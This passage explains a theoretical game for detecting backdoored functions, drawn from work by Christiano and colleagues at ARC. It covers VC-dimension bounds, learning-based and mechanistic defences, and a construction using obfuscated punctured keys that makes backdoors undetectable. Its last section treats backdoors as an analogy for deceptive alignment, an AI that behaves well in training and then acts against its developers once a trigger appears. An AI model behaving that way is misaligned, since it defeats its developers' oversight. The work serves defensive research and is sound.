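5. The defender, who can read the function's full description and draw more inputs from D, accepts or rejects.

The defender should accept the original function and reject the backdoored one. A class of functions is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method does this with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. In this game, a trigger is an ordinary input whose answer the attacker changes, whereas Alice's noise patches never occur in ordinary images.

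### Why the referee draws the trigger

If the attacker could choose the trigger, it could take any two functions that agree on almost all inputs, use an input where they disagree as the trigger, and choose at random which function to call the original. The defender would then be unable to tell which function was the original.

The order of the steps also matters. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, and F contains the functions that answer 1 on exactly one of them. If the attacker saw x* before choosing f, it could choose an f that answers 1 only at x* and an f* that answers 1 only at some other random input. The "backdoor" would then remove the unusual answer at x*. Whether the defender received f or f*, it would see a function that answers 1 at one random input, together with an input that almost always gets the answer 0, so it could do little better than guess.

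In the actual game, the attacker must choose f before the referee draws an input. Suppose f answers 1 only at input 7, and the referee draws 400. f* must then answer 1 at 400 to disagree with f. The defender can reject whenever the answer is 1, since f gives that answer only once in 1,000 cases.

### What a defender with unlimited time can do

The VC dimension of F, written d, is the size of the largest set of inputs that F can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is about 1 − dε, up to a constant factor in front of dε, and never less than ½, because the defender can always guess. As the problem grows, the confidence therefore approaches 1 exactly when dε approaches 0, that is, when ε = o(1/d).

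The defender can't do better. Suppose F can label some set of d inputs in every possible way. The attacker makes these inputs equally likely, picks f by labelling them at random, and creates f* by flipping the label of x*. A random labelling with one flipped label is still a random labelling, so the defender learns nothing. This attack needs ε to be at least 1/d. For smaller ε, the attacker gives d − 1 of the inputs probability ε each and the last input the remaining probability, and never plants the backdoor on that last input. The defender then wins with probability at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, which is 95% when d = 101 and ε = 0.001.

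The defender's method is to relearn the function from examples and compare answers:

1. It draws about 1/(5ε) inputs from D and labels them with the function it received.
2. From these examples alone, it predicts the label of the suspect input.
3. It repeats this many times with fresh examples and takes a majority vote.
4. It rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the function's own answer.

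If the function is f*, the defender wants to predict what f would have answered. A prediction can go wrong if the examples include an input where f and f* disagree. With 1/(5ε) examples, this happens at most a fifth of the time, and because each repetition uses fresh examples, such failures are very unlikely to decide a vote over many repetitions. Using more examples in each repetition would make it more likely to include such an input, so the defender takes many small samples instead of one large one.

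The prediction can also be wrong when all the examples agree with f. A method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth keeps the error rate below d/m with m − 1 examples, where m is about 1/(5ε) here. That rate is an average over random inputs, so it applies to x* only because the referee drew x* at random. An attacker who chose the trigger could pick an input on which the method usually fails.

Christiano and colleagues combine these errors to show that the defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε. With d = 100 and ε = one in a million, that is at least 99.85%.

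For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights, according to the Alignment Research Center's post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. For the encrypted digit network, which has about 6,600 weights, the formula guarantees 99% only if f and f* disagree on at most about one input in ten million. The prediction method takes exponential time, so the result only shows what is possible in principle.

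### Defenders with limited time

A class is efficiently PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in it from random examples, to any desired accuracy and with any desired probability of success. Christiano and colleagues show that every such class is also efficiently defendable, meaning that a polynomial-time defender succeeds whenever ε is below some fixed inverse polynomial. The defender uses the same method as before but replaces the slow prediction step with the efficient learner. It needs about 200 × ln(1/δ) repetitions, or a little over 900 for δ = 1%.

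Defence can also be faster than learning. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after testing k different bits applies to a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. So if a backdoor changes the answer for only a few inputs, each of those inputs must reach a deep leaf in the original tree or the backdoored one. A random input rarely reaches a deep leaf in the original tree, so the defender can reject any input that reaches one.

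For a tree with at most 100 leaves and a confidence of 99%, the rule rejects any input that reaches a leaf after 14 or more questions. It wrongly rejects an ordinary input at most 1% of the time, because there are at most 100 such leaves and each covers less than one input in 10,000. The method works if ε is below one in 100 million, and it takes no longer than running the tree once.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer. The defence isn't easy to extend to other functions. For logical formulas, a defender might look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. But Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a simple one on a single input and has no such gates. On random inputs, every gate receives every combination at least an eighth of the time. The defender would have to rewrite the formula before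 they could expose the backdoor.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, there is no efficient defence for general circuits of polynomial size. The proof uses a puncturable pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key K. The key's owner can "puncture" K at one input x*, producing a new key that computes the function on every input except x*. The output at x* still looks like a random bit to someone with only the punctured key.

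The proof compares three obfuscated circuits:

1. The original function f contains the full key K.
2. An intermediate circuit contains the punctured key and the correct answer for x*, stored separately. It gives the same answers as f on every input, so iO makes the two indistinguishable.
3. The backdoored function f* contains the punctured key and the opposite answer for x*. Telling it from the intermediate circuit would mean telling whether the stored bit is the correct output, which the punctured key doesn't reveal.

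An efficient defender therefore can't distinguish f from f*, even when given x*. With 128-bit inputs, the two functions disagree on one of 2¹²⁸ inputs. A defender with unlimited computation would win easily when ε is this small, but an efficient one can't relearn the function, because its outputs look random. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits of only logarithmic depth, which are also thought to be hard to learn.

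ARC uses backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well during training so that it can act against its developers' wishes later. The original function represents a system that always cooperates, and the trigger represents an input that suggests training is over. ARC considers the analogy limited because the system's own reasoning, rather than a referee's random draw, would determine which inputs set off the behaviour. Relearning the model may not help, since the new model could develop the same problem. Ordinary training is also unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated punctured key, although trained networks are hard to understand in a looser sense. Developers can observe the whole training process, which gives them an advantage over the defender in the game. In the circuit construction, a defender with similar inside knowledge,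 the original key K, could easily recognise the trigger.
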